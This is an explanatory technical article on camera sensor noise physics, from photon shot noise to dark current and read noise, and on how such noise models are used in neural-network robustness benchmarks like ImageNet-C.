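# Camera sensor noise models as robustness tests for neural networks

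## How a camera produces a noisy image, and how a noise test works

Image noise is random variation in pixel values that does not come from the scene. If a camera on a tripod takes two pictures of an evenly lit grey wall, the same pixel will usually have a slightly different value in each. Part of the difference comes from light itself, which arrives as separate photons, and the rest comes from the sensor and its electronics. Neural networks that classify photographs, find pedestrians or label every pixel of a road scene receive noisy images, and engineers want to know how much noise a network tolerates. They usually test this by adding artificial noise to clean images and checking how often the network still gives the right answer. The usefulness of the test depends on how closely the artificial noise resembles a camera's.

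### The statistics of a noisy pixel

Suppose five exposures of the wall give the values 98, 101, 100, 103 and 98 at one pixel. Their mean is 100. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here (4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 4) / 5 = 3.6, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.9. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean signal divided by the standard deviation, here about 53. The variances of independent errors add, so errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine into an error with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

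Camera models rely mainly on two distributions. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average count is $\lambda$, the probability of counting exactly $k$ events is $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$. With an average of 4, a count of 4 occurs about 20% of the time and a count of zero about 2% of the time. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so more light increases the noise but still gives a cleaner picture, because the signal grows faster than the standard deviation. A pixel that collects 4 electrons on average has a standard deviation of 2 and an SNR of 2, while one that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100 and an SNR of 100.

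The Gaussian (or normal) distribution is the bell curve, with density $\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$ for mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. If an amplifier adds a Gaussian error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 electrons, roughly two readings in three are off by less than 3 electrons, and roughly one in twenty is off by more than 6.

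### From photons to a digital number

EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 for measuring cameras, describes how a signal passes through a single pixel. During the exposure, an average of $\mu_p$ photons hit the pixel. The quantum efficiency $\eta$ is the fraction of them that each release one electron, called a photoelectron, in the silicon. For example, with 2,000 photons and a quantum efficiency of 0.5, the pixel collects 1,000 photoelectrons on average. This count follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32 electrons. This variation, called shot noise, is the same for every camera that collects the same number of photoelectrons, however good its electronics are.

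The order of the steps matters in a simulation. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (Konnik and Welsh, 2014) draws the Poisson number in photons and then multiplies it by the quantum efficiency. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.5 × $\sqrt{2000}$, or about 22 electrons, which is too low because multiplying by a constant leaves out the randomness in whether each photon releases an electron. EMVA's version is correct because it draws the Poisson number in electrons.

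Heat also releases electrons in the pixel, with or without light. This dark current adds to the count and, because the electrons appear at random, adds its own Poisson noise. The pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity, and once it is full, more light doesn't raise the count. Wischow, Irmisch and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Noise Source Estimation of a Camera System from an Image*, surveyed existing cameras and took 2,000 to 100,000 electrons as the typical range for this capacity.

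A capacitor then turns the charge into a voltage, and an amplifier increases it. Read noise enters at this point. Konnik and Welsh trace it to several sources, including the transistor that reads the pixel and the resetting of the capacitor before each exposure. The reset can add an error of about 50 electrons if the sensor's circuits do not compensate for it. EMVA models the noise of the readout electronics as a single Gaussian error, without separating these sources.

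Finally an analogue-to-digital converter rounds the voltage to an integer, the digital number (DN) that the camera stores. Rounding adds quantisation error, which spreads evenly over half a step either way and has a variance of 1/12 DN². The system gain $K$ says how many digital numbers one photoelectron produces. If $\mu_e = \eta\mu_p$ is the mean number of photoelectrons and $\sigma_d$ the standard deviation, in electrons, of everything that is present in darkness (read noise and the noise of the dark current), the variance of the stored value is

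$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2(\sigma_d^2 + \mu_e) + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

With a gain of 0.25 DN per electron and dark noise of 5 electrons, the 1,000 photoelectrons raise the stored value by 250 DN. The variance is 0.0625 × (25 + 1000) + 0.08, so the standard deviation is 8 DN and the SNR is 31. If the light falls to a hundredth, ten photoelectrons raise the value by 2.5 DN, the standard deviation is 1.5 DN and the SNR falls to 1.7. The same camera's noise needs quite different descriptions in these two cases because its main source changes. Shot noise accounts for nearly all of the variance in the bright case (1,000 parts in 1,025), but only 10 parts in 35 in the dark case, where the electronics supply most of the rest.

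The converter also limits how large a signal the camera can record. A 12-bit camera stores values up to 4,095, which at this gain corresponds to about 16,000 electrons, even if the pixel could hold 20,000. EMVA warns against confusing the two limits, since the digital one is normally reached first.

Each pixel of a sensor also has its own offset in darkness and its own sensitivity. These differences stay the same from frame to frame, and engineers call them fixed-pattern noise. EMVA reasonably dislikes the term, because nothing varies in time. Konnik and Welsh put the typical spread in sensitivity at 1 to 2%. At 1,000 photoelectrons, a 1% spread is 10 electrons, well below the shot noise of 32. At 16,000, it is 160 electrons, above the shot noise of 126.

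### From the raw image to the finished one

The result so far is a raw image, with values nearly proportional to the amount of light. Most networks instead receive a finished image, which the image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, produces from the raw one. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence of steps.

The ISP subtracts the small positive value that the sensor outputs in darkness, fills in known defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects the fall-off of light towards the corners. Each pixel sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the ISP next interpolates the other two, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore estimates. White balance then scales the three channels to compensate for the colour of the light.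 Next, the ISP applies colour transforms and a tone curve, which compresses the raw data from 10 to 14 bits to 8 to 10. After reducing noise, it applies gamma encoding, which gives dark tones a larger share of the available values. It then resizes the image and compresses it, typically as a JPEG.

Manufacturers arrange these steps differently. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists denoising directly after demosaicing, while Delbracio and colleagues place it late and add that some ISPs denoise twice. Phones often merge a burst of exposures into one picture. Google's HDR+ method combines two to eight frames, and averaging $n$ frames of a static scene divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$.

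The ISP adds little randomness, but nearly every step changes the sensor's noise. Faults can also corrupt the data as it moves through the system. For example, a bit error in memory or on a cable can turn one pixel black or white without affecting its neighbours.

### Five formulas for artificial noise

A noise test rarely simulates this whole chain. It usually applies a formula to the pixel values instead. In the table, $x$ is the clean value of a pixel and $y$ is the noisy one, both on the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255. A program applies the formula to each colour channel separately, then rounds the result and clips it to that scale.

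| Model | Formula | Physical cause | Dependence on brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | $y = K\cdot\text{Poisson}(x/K)$ | Random arrival of photons (shot noise) | Standard deviation grows with the square root of $x$ |
| Gaussian | $y = x + N(0,\sigma^2)$ | Readout electronics (read noise) | None |
| Multiplicative (speckle) | $y = x + x\cdot N(0,\sigma^2)$ | Interference under coherent light such as a laser's; also differences in sensitivity between pixels | Standard deviation grows in proportion to $x$ |
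| Uniform | $y = x + U(-\Delta,\Delta)$ | Rounding in the converter (quantisation error) | None |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | $y = 0$ with probability $p_0$, $255$ with probability $p_1$, otherwise $x$ | Bit errors, defective pixels | The chance of a hit does not depend on $x$; the size of the change does |

Rodríguez-Rodríguez, López-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods*, use the Poisson, Gaussian, uniform and impulse forms and base them on the EMVA model. They also multiply $x$ by a brightness factor between 0.1 and 1.0 to imitate dim light. Konnik and Welsh apply the multiplicative form to differences in pixel sensitivity.

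The formula in the Poisson row divides $x$ by the gain $K$ to convert digital numbers (DN) to photoelectrons, makes the random draw in those units, and multiplies by $K$ to restore the original scale. If $K$ is 0.1, a pixel value of 100 stands for 1,000 photoelectrons, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3 DN. If $K$ is 1, the same value stands for 100 photoelectrons, and the standard deviation is 10 DN. A larger gain therefore means more noise at the same pixel value. The division assumes that $x$ is proportional to the light, which is true for a raw image but not for a gamma-encoded one.

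### The basic test

To run a noise test, an engineer first records a trained network's score on clean images with correct labels. She then adds one type of noise at a known strength to every image, records the score again, and repeats this at other strengths. Only the noise changes, so the drop in the score measures its effect.

The score depends on the task. Classification tests use accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly, and the top-1 error rate is one minus accuracy. Object detection tests use mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Segmentation tests, in which the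 network assigns a class to every pixel, use mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the mean over all classes.

The "clean" images used in a noise test can already contain noise. Wischow and colleagues ran three noise estimators on the original images of two driving datasets and found standard deviations of up to about 5 DN in KITTI and up to 1.25 DN in Udacity. A test that adds weak noise to KITTI images may therefore be adding it to images that already contain a comparable amount.

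### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

The common format for such tests comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Before it, studies chose their own distortions and strengths, which made results hard to compare and favorable ones easy to select. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). The others are four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Speckle noise belongs to a separate set of four corruptions that developers may use for tuning. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 versions of the test, and researchers are supposed to evaluate networks that have not trained on any of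 them. The benchmark's images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, which slightly alters the added noise before a network receives it.

Fog and a slight change of brightness are not equally hard, and Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the top-1 error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

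$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the five levels. ResNet-50, a newer network, has a corruption error of 80% under the same noise, so it misclassifies about 71% of images. Its error rate on clean images is 23.9%.

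By this measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust, but it starts with a much lower clean error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error and so compares only how much accuracy each one loses. ResNet-50 loses about 47 percentage points under Gaussian noise, and AlexNet, which misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, loses about 45. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 104%, so by this measure it does slightly worse than AlexNet. A claim that one network withstands noise better than another means little unless the reader knows which of the two ratios it uses.

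Averaging over severity levels also hides the level at which a network begins to fail. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image networks, reports results at each level for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise does so from severity 4. The benchmark omits severity 5 on the grounds that the corruption often hides the object. Severity levels are also not physical quantities, so relating level 3 of shot noise to a number of photoelectrons or a camera setting requires a conversion.

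The rule against training on the corruptions has become harder to keep. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain many of them, and that recent models score close to the ceiling on such benchmarks. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Their examples are blur and JPEG artefacts, so the argument applies to sensor noise only to the extent that the scraped photographs are noisy too.

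The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of correctness. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames with very small changes. In the noise sequences the first frame $x_1$ is clean and every later frame $x_j$ is the same picture with fresh, faint noise. The flip probability is the share of noisy frames on which the network's top answer differs from its answer on the clean one. In $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each there are $m(n-1)$ noisy frames, and if the answer differs on $D$ of them, then

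$$FP = \frac{D}{m(n-1)}.$$

AlexNet's prediction flips on 23.65% of frames with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50's flips 59% as often, or on about 14% of frames. Flip probability is calculated without the correct labels, so a network that gives every image the same label would get a perfect score of zero. The measure is therefore only useful alongside an error rate.

### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

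Both benchmarks measure average-case performance, meaning how often the network is right, or consistent, when the disturbance is drawn independently of the network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions, $\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$, where $y$ now stands for the correct label. They define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any change $\delta$ below a size limit $b$ can cause, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$. Sensor noise does not depend on the network, so a good score in a noise test is no evidence of safety against an attacker. Success at one also does not require success at the other. Adversarial logit pairing, a training method intended to defend against attacks, failed when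 other researchers attacked it, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with it flipped its answers about 41% less often under ordinary perturbations.

The formal definition of average-case robustness weights each corruption by its frequency in the real world. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to all 15 corruptions and all five severity levels, so its weights are not based on how often a particular camera, on a particular road at night, produces noise of that kind and strength.

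## Photon-counting noise

The statistics of shot noise follow almost entirely from the assumption that photons arrive independently. A simulation needs only one camera parameter, the system gain $K$, but it must apply its steps in the right order.

### Why the count follows a Poisson distribution

Divide an exposure into $n$ equal slots, so short that a pixel almost never releases more than one photoelectron in any of them. If the light is steady and the pixel releases $\lambda$ photoelectrons per exposure on average, each slot produces one with probability $\lambda/n$, whatever happened in the other slots. The probability of exactly $k$ photoelectrons is then

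$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^k\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

As the slots get shorter and $n$ grows, $\binom{n}{k}/n^k$ approaches $1/k!$ and the last factor approaches $e^{-\lambda}$. The result is the Poisson formula, $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$.

We can use the same slots to show why the variance equals the mean. Each slot's count is 1 with probability $p = \lambda/n$ and 0 otherwise. Since $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$, the mean of the squared count is also $p$, so the variance is $p - p^2$. The slots are independent, so their variances add, giving the whole exposure a variance of $n(p - p^2) = \lambda - \lambda^2/n$, which approaches $\lambda$ as $n$ grows.

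Some cameras detect photons in a way that closely matches this derivation. A single-photon avalanche diode (SPAD) is a pixel in which one photoelectron sets off an avalanche of charge large enough to register as a digital pulse. In each very short frame, the pixel outputs 1 if it detected at least one photon and 0 if it detected none. *One Photon, Many Worlds* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models the sum of $N$ such frames as a binomial count with mean $N\rho$ and variance $N\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the chance of a detection in one frame. At an average of 0.01 photons per frame, the variance is only about 1% below the mean.

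The number of detected photons still follows a Poisson distribution when the sensor misses some, provided each photon has the same independent chance of detection. The probability per slot is smaller, but the derivation is the same. *Accurate Simulation Pipeline for Passive Single-Photon Imaging* (Suonsivu, Salmela and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a SPAD simulator that draws a Poisson number of photons and then deletes each one at random with the probability that the pixel misses it. This gives the same distribution as drawing the number of electrons directly from a Poisson distribution.

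Suonsivu and colleagues checked the simulator against a commercial SPAD camera under steady, uniform light. Over 10,000 frames, the real pixels detected 470 photons on average and the simulated ones 457. The close means mainly confirm the calibration, but the histograms of counts also matched well. In brighter light the real histogram was wider than the simulated one, which they attribute to differences in sensitivity between pixels. The spread of pixel values across one picture of a grey wall therefore overstates shot noise, and repeated exposures of the same pixel give a better estimate.

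### More light, less relative noise

Because the variance equals the mean, a Poisson count with mean $\lambda$ has an SNR of $\lambda/\sqrt{\lambda} = \sqrt{\lambda}$.

| Mean photoelectrons | Standard deviation (e-) | Noise relative to signal | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 |

Doubling the SNR takes four times the light. The pixel's full-well capacity therefore limits the SNR of a single exposure, to about 45 for a pixel that holds 2,000 electrons and about 316 for one that holds 100,000. Some authors, including Lee and colleagues, define SNR as the square of this ratio, which makes it proportional to the light.

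### The variance in digital numbers

If the count has mean $\lambda$, a camera with gain $K$ stores a signal with mean $x = K\lambda$. Multiplying by $K$ multiplies the variance by $K^2$, so

$$\sigma^2 = K^2\lambda = K \cdot K\lambda = Kx.$$

The variance is $K$ times the signal $x$, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{Kx}$. As long as pixel values are proportional to the light, $K$ is the only parameter needed to calculate the shot noise at any brightness.

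Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues used the datasheets of four commercial sensors to set a range of 0.01 to 0.1 DN per electron for the gain $K$ in 8-bit images. At mid-grey, a pixel value of 128, a gain of 0.01 corresponds to 12,800 photoelectrons and a standard deviation of 1.1 DN, and a gain of 0.1 corresponds to 1,280 photoelectrons and 3.6 DN. They also tested gains from 0.2 to 1.0 to cover harder conditions.

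### Simulating a darker exposure

To simulate shot noise in dim light, Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues put their brightness factor $b$ inside the Poisson draw, so $y = K \cdot \text{Poisson}(bx/K)$. The program divides the pixel value by $K$, multiplies by $b$ to get the mean count in the darker exposure, draws a Poisson count with this mean, and then multiplies that count by $K$. Finally, it rounds and clips the result.

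In a camera with a gain of 0.1, reducing the light on a mid-grey pixel to a tenth lowers its mean photoelectron count from 1,280 to 128. The new count has a standard deviation of 11.3. In digital numbers, the pixel now has a mean of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 1.13, so its SNR is 11.3.

Suppose the program instead adds the noise first and then darkens the image. The pixel starts at 128 DN with a standard deviation of 3.6 DN. Multiplying by 0.1 reduces these to 12.8 and 0.36 DN, so the darkened image keeps the bright exposure's SNR of 36. The variance should be $bKx$, but this order gives $b^2Kx$, which makes the standard deviation $\sqrt{b}$ times the correct value. At a hundredth of the light, for example, the simulated noise is a tenth of what it should be.

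In *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection*, Cui, Qi and colleagues (2022) use the correct order to make training images for a night-time detector. Their program converts a finished photograph back to an approximate raw image, reduces the light to between 1% and 100% of the original, adds shot noise and read noise, and then reapplies the camera's processing. They argue that simpler methods, which darken the finished image and sometimes add Gaussian noise, carry over poorly to real night photographs.

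The formula gives a dark image, but a real camera often amplifies the signal to compensate for weak light. To imitate this, the program divides the drawn value by $b$ before rounding. The pixel in the example returns to 128 DN, with a standard deviation of 11.3 DN. The SNR is the same as in the dark version because amplification scales signal and noise together. The brightened version isolates the effect of the noise, whereas a network that fails on the dark version may be failing because of the darkness or the noise.

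The original photograph's own noise matters less when the image is strongly darkened. If the same camera took the photograph, the variance of the result is $bKx + b^2Kx$, where the second term is the photograph's own noise after darkening. That term raises the standard deviation by about 5% when $b = 0.1$ and by 41% when $b = 1$, so simulating normal exposure requires a much cleaner original than simulating night.

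### When a Gaussian can replace the Poisson distribution

Many programs use a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to the signal, $y = x + \sqrt{Kx}\cdot N(0,1)$. This has the right mean and variance at every brightness. However, the Gaussian is symmetric and continuous and can go below zero, whereas Poisson counts are non-negative whole numbers whose distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The skewness of a Poisson distribution, a measure of this asymmetry, is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. It is 0.1 at a mean of 100 photoelectrons, which hardly matters, and 1 at a mean of one photoelectron.

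When the mean is 10, fewer than 0.1% of Gaussian draws are negative, but when the mean is 1, about 16% are. Programs usually clip negative values to zero, which raises the average by 8% when the mean is 1 and makes the darkest parts of the image too bright. The Gaussian also produces too few high values. With a mean of 4, a Poisson count reaches 10 or more about 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the Gaussian, so the Poisson image has nearly three times as many conspicuously bright pixels in its shadows.

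The Gaussian approximation is therefore adequate if every part of the image that matters has at least a few tens of photoelectrons per pixel, as almost all of a normally exposed picture does. At a gain of 0.1, for example, even a pixel value of 5 corresponds to 50 photoelectrons. If the picture is darkened to a tenth of its brightness, the same pixel has only 5 photoelectrons, and the approximation begins to fail in the shadows but still works well in the highlights.

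The Gaussian is useful in training because it can be differentiated. *Deep Feature-specific Imaging* (Lu and Velten, 2025) optimises a camera's light-modulating masks together with the network that classifies its measurements. This requires the derivative of the error with respect to the masks, and a Poisson draw provides no usable derivative. In the Gaussian version, the random number comes from a fixed distribution and is multiplied by the square root of the signal, which is a smooth function, so the derivative exists. Lu and Velten switch back to true Poisson draws for testing. An ordinary noise test does not need derivatives either, so there is little reason to prefer the Gaussian there.

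Data from real cameras also favour the Poisson distribution over the signal-dependent Gaussian as an approximation to the total noise, although a modified Poisson model may fit better still. Pure Poisson noise is still an incomplete camera model because the electronics also add noise.

### ImageNet-C's shot noise in photoelectrons

ImageNet-C sets the strength of its shot noise with a number $c$, which is 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at severity levels 1 to 5. It scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by $c$, draws Poisson counts, divides by $c$ and clips the result. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) generated its own test images the same way, rounding the clipped values to 8 bits. It added four stronger levels to the benchmark's five because no published set covered the whole range from clean images to pure noise.

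The number $c$ is the mean count at full white. White is 255 on the 8-bit scale, so the equivalent gain is $K = 255/c$. The table gives the values for a mid-grey pixel, with the standard deviation before clipping.

| Severity | $c$ | Equivalent $K$ (DN/e-) | Mean photoelectrons at mid-grey | Standard deviation (DN) | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4.25 | 30 | 23 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 10.2 | 13 | 36 | 3.5 |
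| 3 | 12 | 21.3 | 6.0 | 52 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 51 | 2.5 | 81 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 85 | 1.5 | 104 | 1.2 |

Even severity 1, the mildest level, is far noisier than a normal exposure. Its standard deviation is 23 DN, compared with about 1 to 4 DN at gains of 0.01 to 0.1. A camera with a gain of 0.1 would reach severity 1 only if it collected about 1/42 of the light and then brightened the picture. That is an underexposure of 5.4 stops, where each stop halves the light. Severity 5 would take nearly ten stops. A network's score at these levels gives little information about how well it performs under shot noise in daylight.

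These equivalences are nominal because the benchmark treats gamma-encoded values as photon counts. The table is a guide to the order of magnitude, and no camera setting reproduces a given level exactly.

At the strongest levels, clipping also darkens highlights. At severity 5, the program clips every count above 3 to white, so a count can only produce the values 0, 85, 170 and 255. A white area should average 3 counts, but clipping reduces the higher counts to 3 and leaves the lower ones unchanged, so the average falls to about 2.3 counts, or 198 DN.

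The benchmark's shot noise also leaves out read noise, which is present in all ordinary cameras. At severity 5, a mid-grey pixel averages 1.5 photoelectrons and therefore has a shot-noise variance of 1.5. Read noise of 2 electrons, a good value for a conventional sensor, would add a variance of 4. At such low counts, pure Poisson noise describes single-photon detectors better than conventional sensors.

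### Recognition with a few photons per pixel

There are two main types of photon-counting sensor. SPADs register single photons and have no read noise, but they cannot distinguish one photon from several that arrive within the same detection window (*Fast Vision in the Dark*, 2025). Quanta image sensors use very small pixels without an avalanche and can count several photons. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (Gnanasambandam and Chan, 2020) gives their read noise as 0.25 electrons. If that noise is Gaussian, a reading is off by more than half an electron only about 5% of the time, so rounding usually recovers the true count. With 2 electrons of read noise, the figure is about 80%.

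A network can recognise objects at these light levels because it combines many pixels. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. A single pixel with an average of one photoelectron has an SNR of 1, but a uniform patch of 10 by 10 such pixels collects an average of 100 photoelectrons and has an SNR of 10. Large shapes therefore remain visible in light too weak to show fine texture.

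Gnanasambandam and Chan simulated a quanta image sensor and a conventional one with 2 electrons of read noise, and trained a network to classify ten dog breeds from the raw images. Training also pushed this "student" network's internal features for each noisy image towards those that a "teacher" network produced for the clean version. With an average of 4 photons per pixel, the student classified 72.9% of images correctly with the quanta sensor and 69.8% with the conventional one. At 0.25 photons per pixel, the gap widened to 23.1 percentage points.

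Both simulated sensors had the same shot noise, so the widening gap comes from the read noise. At 4 photons, the SNR of a pixel is 2.0 with the quanta sensor and 1.4 with the conventional one, but at 0.25 photons it is 0.45 and 0.12, respectively. Accuracy with the quanta sensor at 0.25 photons was around 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training with a teacher also made a large difference. At 1 photon per pixel, the student reached 62.7%, while a network with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of noisy images without a teacher, reached 53.9%.

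Gnanasambandam and Chan repeated the comparison with real cameras pointed at a monitor, and the quanta sensor again did better. With only 30 pictures at each light level, one picture changes the accuracy by more than three points, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

Suonsivu and colleagues tested how well a network trained on simulated noise performs on images from a real sensor. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on simulated SPAD images of handwritten digits, then tested it on SPAD camera images of a printed chart of 256 digits. A white pixel detected an average of about 4 photons at the dimmest setting and 33 at the brightest, according to their simulator's formulas. A network trained at a single, much brighter level classified 83.9% of the digits correctly at the dimmest setting and 91.8% at the brightest. Training on a range of light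 levels raised accuracy to 90.9% at the dimmest setting and left it unchanged at the brightest.

Accuracy on the original digital files of the same digits was 96.6%. Shot noise probably explains little of the remaining gap of about five points, because eight times as much light raised accuracy by less than one point. The real camera also had "hot" pixels, which fire far too often in darkness, and the researchers did not correct them before classification.

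Lee and colleagues report better results at lower light, but in simulation and with an ideal sensor. They trained a generative model to produce clean images that could have caused a given SPAD measurement, then used an ordinary classifier to read the digit in each image. The classifier's accuracy passed 99% with 250 frames, or an average of about 2.5 photons at the brightest pixel. QR codes were readable from about 100 frames (1 photon) after restoration, while a standard QR reader needed about 5,000 frames (50 photons) without it. Raw images made from between about 100 and 5,000 frames therefore contained enough information to recover the code, even though the standard reader failed on them. A network that fails a shot-noise test may also be failing on images that contain enough information for a correct answer.

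The amount of light needed depends on the task. For simulated images of a straight edge, the edge's position became stable at about 20 frames, but its angle only at about 100. Lee and colleagues see a common transition across their tasks at 20 to 50 frames, but their simulated faces received ten times as much light per frame as the other images, so frame counts for the two can't be compared directly as measures of light.

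The generative model also adds a risk of producing the wrong face, because it has learned what faces look like and generates one even when the measurement contains almost no information. A standard landmark detector found eyes, nose and mouth on every generated face, but failed on raw measurements of up to 10,000 frames. Detecting a face in the output is no evidence that the output is correct, so Lee and colleagues had to compare the landmarks with those of a well-exposed image of the same person.

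## Noise from heat and electronics: the Gaussian model and its limits

A camera with its lens cap on still records noise. Heat releases electrons in the pixels, and the circuits that read the pixels add errors. Noise tests usually represent this noise with one independent Gaussian error per pixel. This model works well for a normally exposed picture but less well for one taken in the dark, where noise from heat and electronics matters most.

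### Dark current and temperature

The dark signal is the number of electrons that heat releases in a pixel during one exposure, and it equals the dark current multiplied by the exposure time. Konnik and Welsh report that the dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. *Dark Current*, a technical page from the camera maker Teledyne Vision Solutions, gives 6 to 7 °C. The dark signal has its own shot noise, whose standard deviation is the square root of the dark signal.

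For example, a sensor whose dark current is 10 electrons per second at 25 °C and doubles every 8 °C has a dark signal of 0.33 electrons in a 1/30 s exposure at 25 °C. At 85 °C, after 7.5 doublings, the current is 181 times as high and the dark signal is about 60 electrons. The last two columns of the table combine the dark signal's shot noise with the read noise of a good sensor (2 electrons) and a more ordinary one (5 electrons).

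| Sensor temperature | Dark signal (e-) | Its shot noise (e-) | Total with 2 e- read noise | Total with 5 e- read noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.33 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 45 °C | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 65 °C | 10.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 85 °C | 60 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

Heat contributes as much noise as the electronics when the dark signal equals the square of the read noise. With 2 electrons of read noise, the dark signal must reach 4 electrons, which happens at about 54 °C in the example. With 5 electrons of read noise, it must reach 25 electrons, which happens at about 75 °C. Short exposures reduce the effect, and at 1/1000 s the same sensor collects fewer than 2 dark electrons even at 85 °C. The effect is also small in bright light. In a pixel with 1,000 photoelectrons, 60 dark electrons raise the total noise by only 3%.

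Wischow and colleagues took temperatures of 0 to 80 °C and exposure times of 0.001 to 0.2 s as typical for the cameras of mobile machines. At 80 °C and 0.2 s, the example sensor would collect about 235 dark electrons, with a standard deviation of 15. The camera can subtract the average dark signal but not this random variation.

The doubling rule is too crude to predict the dark signal precisely across a 60 °C range. With a doubling interval of 6 °C, the dark signal at 85 °C would be about 340 electrons instead of 60. Konnik and Welsh give a physical formula in which dark current is proportional to $T^{3/2}e^{-E/2kT}$, where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E$ is the energy needed to free an electron in silicon, about 1.1 electronvolts. This formula implies doubling about every 8.5 °C at room temperature but only every 12 °C near 85 °C, so the example sensor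 would reach about 22 electrons. For one type of CCD sensor, Konnik and Welsh add a second term that grows roughly twice as fast and so matters more as the sensor warms. An engineer who needs the dark signal of a hot camera should therefore measure it at that temperature.

### Reset and amplifier noise

When the sensor resets a pixel's capacitor, thermal motion leaves a random error in the voltage, with standard deviation $\sqrt{kT/C}$ for a capacitance $C$. Engineers call this kTC noise. At 25 °C, a capacitance of 15 femtofarads gives an error of 0.5 millivolts, or 49 electrons, close to the measured figure of about 50. The error is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so warming the sensor from 25 to 85 °C increases it by only 10%. EMVA's assumption that only dark current depends on temperature is therefore a reasonable simplification.

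Most high-performance sensors remove much of the reset noise by correlated double sampling. The circuit measures the voltage once after the reset and again when the charge has arrived, then subtracts the first reading from the second. Both readings contain the same reset error, so it cancels. Konnik and Welsh note that this works fully in CCD sensors, while some pixel designs in CMOS sensors, the type in most cameras, keep part of the error. The subtraction also increases the thermal error, because the two readings have independent thermal errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 2 electrons, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 electrons.

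The pixel's amplifier, called a source follower, adds three further kinds of noise. Thermal noise comes from the amplifier's electrical resistance and changes from one reading to the next. Flicker noise is strongest at low frequencies, so it resembles a slow drift. Random telegraph noise occurs when a defect in the transistor captures an electron and later releases it, which makes the output jump between separate levels. The amplifier contributes about 1 electron of noise in high-end sensors and can contribute much more in industrial ones.

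### Why the sum is roughly Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent errors approaches a Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each one, provided none of them dominates. A few errors can be enough. A single rounding error has a flat distribution and never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations, but the sum of four exceeds two standard deviations 4.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian. Thermal noise is already Gaussian, and the shot noise of a large dark signal is nearly so. A single Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the separate variances therefore describes the noise in a typical pixel fairly well.

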